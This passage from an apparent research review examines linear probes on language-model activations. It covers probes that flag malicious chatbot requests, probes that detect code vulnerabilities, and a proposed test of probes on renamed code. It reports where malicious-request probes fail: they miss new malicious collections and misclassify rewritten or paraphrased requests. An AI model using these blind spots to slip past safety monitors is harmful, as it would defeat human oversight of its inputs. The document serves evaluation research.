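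A control task closer to the original would measure how easily a probe can read names. An experimenter could randomly assign one of two labels to each common first word in function names, so that `parse_header` and `parse_date` share a label and `load_config` may have the other. If the probe predicts these labels well for new functions, names are easy to read at that layer, and a vulnerability probe there could use them.

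### Probes for malicious requests

The most detailed evidence that probes rely on wording comes from those meant to detect malicious requests to chatbots. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on the last token's vector in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one collection of malicious requests with one of harmless requests. The table gives the range of accuracies, and its last two rows cover three of the models and a wider choice of training data.

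| Test requests | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collections | both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly, a new harmless collection | harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench, a new malicious collection | malicious | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench, another malicious collection | malicious | 0.4–43.4% |
| Malicious requests made harmless | harmless | 8.0–37.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | harmless | 82.7–100% |

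On HarmBench and AdvBench, accuracy fell by more than 60 points in 26 of 28 comparisons. A badly placed threshold could explain some of this drop, and the paper doesn't report AUROC. But when the malicious training requests came from the ForbiddenQuestions collection, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's malicious ones. This may be because the malicious training examples were questions, while the harmless ones were mostly instructions, like HarmBench's requests.

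Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes relied on sentence patterns by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". This edit changes the correct label from harmful to harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting requests. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified most of them as harmless.

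Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of the malicious collections. That is plausible, but the paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because these probes tend to classify any unfamiliar request as harmless, including most of those in HarmBench. Paraphrasing the original malicious requests in the same way would show whether the probes still classify them as malicious.

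A separate test examined the effect of single words, using harmless requests from the XSTest collection that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these requests.

Two baselines also indicate that high scores on the training collections require very little understanding. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on held-out requests from these collections, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 94% to 98%.

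When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They infer that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked only about the ordinary collections, not the altered requests, so the models might have relied on wording too. They also describe superficial learning as inherent to probing, but they varied only the type of probe and never trained one on harmful requests paired with their harmless versions. That training would make sentence patterns useless as a cue.

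Other probes have kept some of their accuracy when the wording was misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, their accuracy fell from above 92% to between 60% and 62%, while classifiers that read only the text fell to between 36% and 39%. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which studies how models represent moral reasoning, word-based classifiers fell from 100% to chance on rewritten questions. A probe still scored 59.4%, so it had learned more than the word statistics of its training data, but matching a hand-made list of keywords scored higher, at 75.0%.

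### Two studies of vulnerability probes

Wiryadi tested whether linear probes could find vulnerabilities that the same models missed when asked directly. Each of the five open models had one probe, fitted on pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions with four types of flaw, including SQL injection. The test used real vulnerabilities of other types, 147 of which had been repaired by changing a single function. The table shows how often the vulnerable version scored higher than its repair, where chance would give 50%.

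| Model | Probe, new flaw types | 95% interval | Best prompt, new flaw types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 52.8–68.8 | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 57.8–73.7 | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 52.7–68.5 | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 58.6–74.3 | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 55.2–70.9 | 56.2% |

All five probes beat chance, but their advantage over prompts that asked the model to reason first was statistically significant for only one model. On a separate set of vulnerabilities that shared a flaw type with the training data, the probes ranked 64.5% to 79.8% of the pairs correctly.

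Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on C code in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. They took the difference between the average vulnerable vector and the average repaired vector, and found that the vulnerable version lay further in that direction in 87% to 88% of held-out pairs. Probes that classified single functions reached an AUROC of at most 0.648, while probes that distinguished between two types of flaw reached a median AUROC of 0.877.

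Melo and colleagues conclude that the models represent vulnerability mainly as a comparison between two versions of code. A simpler explanation is that the probe picks up a weak signal that is easier to see within pairs. By analogy, shoes make everyone taller, so you can always tell which of two height measurements of the same person was taken with shoes on, but you can hardly tell from a stranger's height whether they are wearing shoes.

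The same reasoning can account for the figures. Suppose vulnerable versions score higher by Δ on average, scores within each class have a standard deviation of σ, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of τ. If everything is normally distributed, then

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(Δ/τ) and AUROC = Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Getting 87.5% of pairs right requires Δ = 1.15τ, and an AUROC of 0.648 requires Δ = 0.54σ. Both hold if the scores of the two versions of a function have a correlation of about 0.89, which is unsurprising for two nearly identical texts. This is only a rough model, since the two published figures come from slightly different probes, but it needs no special form of representation.

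The probe may also have scored an AUROC of 0.877 on flaw types simply by recognizing what the code does. Code that builds database queries looks different from code that copies memory, whether or not either has a flaw. Melo and colleagues used only vulnerable functions in this test. Repeating it on the repaired versions would show how much of the score comes from the code's topic. If the AUROC stayed near 0.877, the original score would not be evidence that the probe detects flaws.

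### What pairing controls

Here is a Python function that reads a report from a folder, followed by its repair:

```python
def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
    return open(path).read()
```

```python
def read_report(name):
    safe_path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, name))
    if not safe_path.startswith(BASE + os.sep):
        raise ValueError(name)
    return open(safe_path).read()
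```

In the original, an attacker can pass a name like `../secrets` to read a file outside the folder. The repair rejects such names, assuming that `BASE` is a full path without links.

Both versions contain `read_report`, `name` and `BASE`, so a probe cannot rank them by whether those words are present. The project, the topic and the author's style largely cancel out too. But a probe could still rank the pair correctly by noticing that

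- the repair is longer,
- it has an `if` and a `raise`,
- a variable's name now contains "safe",
- the new check covers the path that the function opens.

Only the last of these shows that the probe responds to the concept. Renaming `path` and `safe_path` to the same placeholder removes the clue in the name but leaves the code's length and extra statements unchanged.

Function length could strongly affect these results. Always labelling the shorter version of a function as the vulnerable one would be right for at least 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. Wiryadi's probes get 61% to 67%, though the rule might do worse on Wiryadi's pairs. All five probes also pool by taking maximum values, which tend to rise with function length. Wiryadi reports no test for length, names or word counts, despite citing evidence that renaming a variable can change a prompted model's verdict.

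Melo and colleagues did not rename identifiers, but they did control for length, because the vulnerable functions in their main dataset are 20% longer on average. They estimated how the vectors depend on length and subtracted that part. The AUROC for single functions stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, but they give no corrected figure for the ordering of pairs, where length could matter more. They also describe fitting one such correction separately for vulnerable and safe code, which makes the correction depend on the label.

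Two of their other results could reflect a shortcut. The direction correctly orders 87% to 88% of pairs at the third layer and does not improve until the twenty-third, although following data through a function should take more processing than noticing an added statement. A direction learned from one family of flaws also correctly orders an average of 83.9% of the pairs from other families. This could mean that the models represent vulnerability in general, or that repairs of all kinds tend to look alike.

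Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may track code changes in general. They suggest comparing it with pairs from ordinary refactoring, but such data is scarce for C. An experimenter could instead create the pairs by adding a redundant check to functions that are already safe. The label stays the same, so a probe that tracks vulnerability should score the two versions about equally. If the probe usually scores the version with the extra check as safer, it is responding to code that looks like a repair.

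A probe trained on pairs of programs that differ by a single bug can still learn something narrower than the concept. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) inserted one bug into each of many correct programs and fitted a direction to the resulting pairs. Its accuracy at identifying the correct program was 83.3% on held-out pairs from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, but 19.6% when the choice was among four independently written programs, below the 25% expected by chance. A direction fitted to correct programs and models' actual failed attempts reached 56.7%.

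Ribeiro and colleagues also added versions of the buggy programs with new names and structure, and the results hardly changed. They interpret this as evidence that the direction does not depend on surface features. But they rewrote only the buggy programs, so the rewriting style itself could have indicated a bug.

### A test on renamed code

The closest existing test comes from Vasson and colleagues, who probed five models for a variable's role, such as holding the best value found so far. They fitted the probes on original code and then, without refitting, tested them on pairs in which they had renamed that variable. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUROC of a classifier that read the code's text fell from 0.740 to 0.723. The probes did not depend on the variable's name, but all other names and comments were unchanged.

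They also edited programs so that the variable lost its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases, but still classified 68% to 71% of the edited versions as having the role. A probe can therefore respond to the loss of the role and still be a poor detector at a fixed threshold.

No published study seems to have run this kind of test on a vulnerability probe. It could go as follows.

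1. Collect patch pairs in which the visible code settles the label, and keep related programs on the same side of the split. Use enough pairs. If renaming reverses the order of 20% of pairs, 147 pairs give a 95% margin of about 7 points on the net change, while 1,618 give about 2.

2. Fit the probe on original code. Choose the layer, the pooling and the threshold on original validation code, then freeze them all.

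3. Score the test functions with their original names and with several sets of random placeholders. Use the same placeholder for the same variable in both versions of a pair, and keep the number of tokens similar. Report the AUROC for single functions, the share of pairs in the right order and the accuracy at the frozen threshold.

4. Score a conflict set built from the same pairs with the frozen probe.

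5. Refit the probe on renamed training code and test it on renamed code. Do this once with the original layer and once with a layer chosen on renamed validation code. The choice can matter a lot, as Ribeiro and colleagues raised their 19.6% to 32.9% just by choosing the layer on the benchmark's own tasks.

6. Run a word-count classifier, a length rule and a probe on the model's input embeddings on the same functions, fitting the classifier and the embedding probe to both original and renamed code.

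7. Add the redundant checks described above, and see whether they move the scores.

The embeddings in step 6 are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any processing. If e(t) is the embedding of token t and the probe averages over n tokens, its score apart from the constant is

w·h(x) = (w·e(t₁) + w·e(t₂) + … + w·e(tₙ)) / n.

In models that add no position information at this stage, each token adds the same amount wherever it appears, so this probe is a weighted word count. If a probe on a later layer does better, it must be using information about how the tokens combine. On the original code, that information could still be a name, since a model may split `safe_path` into several tokens and recognise the whole name only after some processing. Testing on renamed code mostly rules out this explanation.

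Most current language models process text from left to right, so the vector at a token cannot contain information from later tokens. This also provides a negative control. Vasson and colleagues found that probes applied at the variable itself, often before the code that determined its role, ordered only 50% to 59% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 86% to 92% for probes applied after that code. A vulnerability probe that uses only the tokens before the first difference between two versions should give both versions the same score. If it does well on single functions using only those tokens, it is relying on context rather than on the flaw.

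### What each outcome would mean

| Frozen probe on renamed code | Refitted probe on renamed code | The probe | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its score | Scores about the same, well above the baselines | It does not need the original names. | Its activations predict the label without them, in a way that word counts do not explain. |
| Keeps its score | Scores about the same as the baselines | It relies on cues that survive renaming, such as length or library calls. | There is no evidence of more than surface features. |
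| Loses much of it | Recovers, well above the baselines | It relied on names, or the placeholders shifted the vectors. | Its activations held other useful information that the original fit did not use. |
| Loses much of it | Recovers only to the level of the baselines | It relied on names, and the new probe has probably found another shortcut. | There is no evidence of more than surface features. |
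| Loses much of it | Stays low | It depended on names. | A linear probe finds little else at this layer. Other layers or a direct question may still reveal the concept. |

The conflict set adds information in every row, because a probe that copes with placeholders may still give more weight to names than to code, as in the example with two numbers. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe had learned a shallow rule about which of two slots was larger, and its AUROC fell to 0.000 at two layers when the researchers flipped the rule. The probe still read its feature perfectly, but the feature now predicted the opposite label.

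Even the best probe result shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it when it writes or reviews code. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Vasson and colleagues removed directions associated with a variable's role while Gemma 2 2B wrote programs. The role disappeared in 41 of 91 cases, but only 2 of those programs passed their tests. Across the three models they tried, removing these directions did not clearly change roles in working programs more often than removing random directions did.
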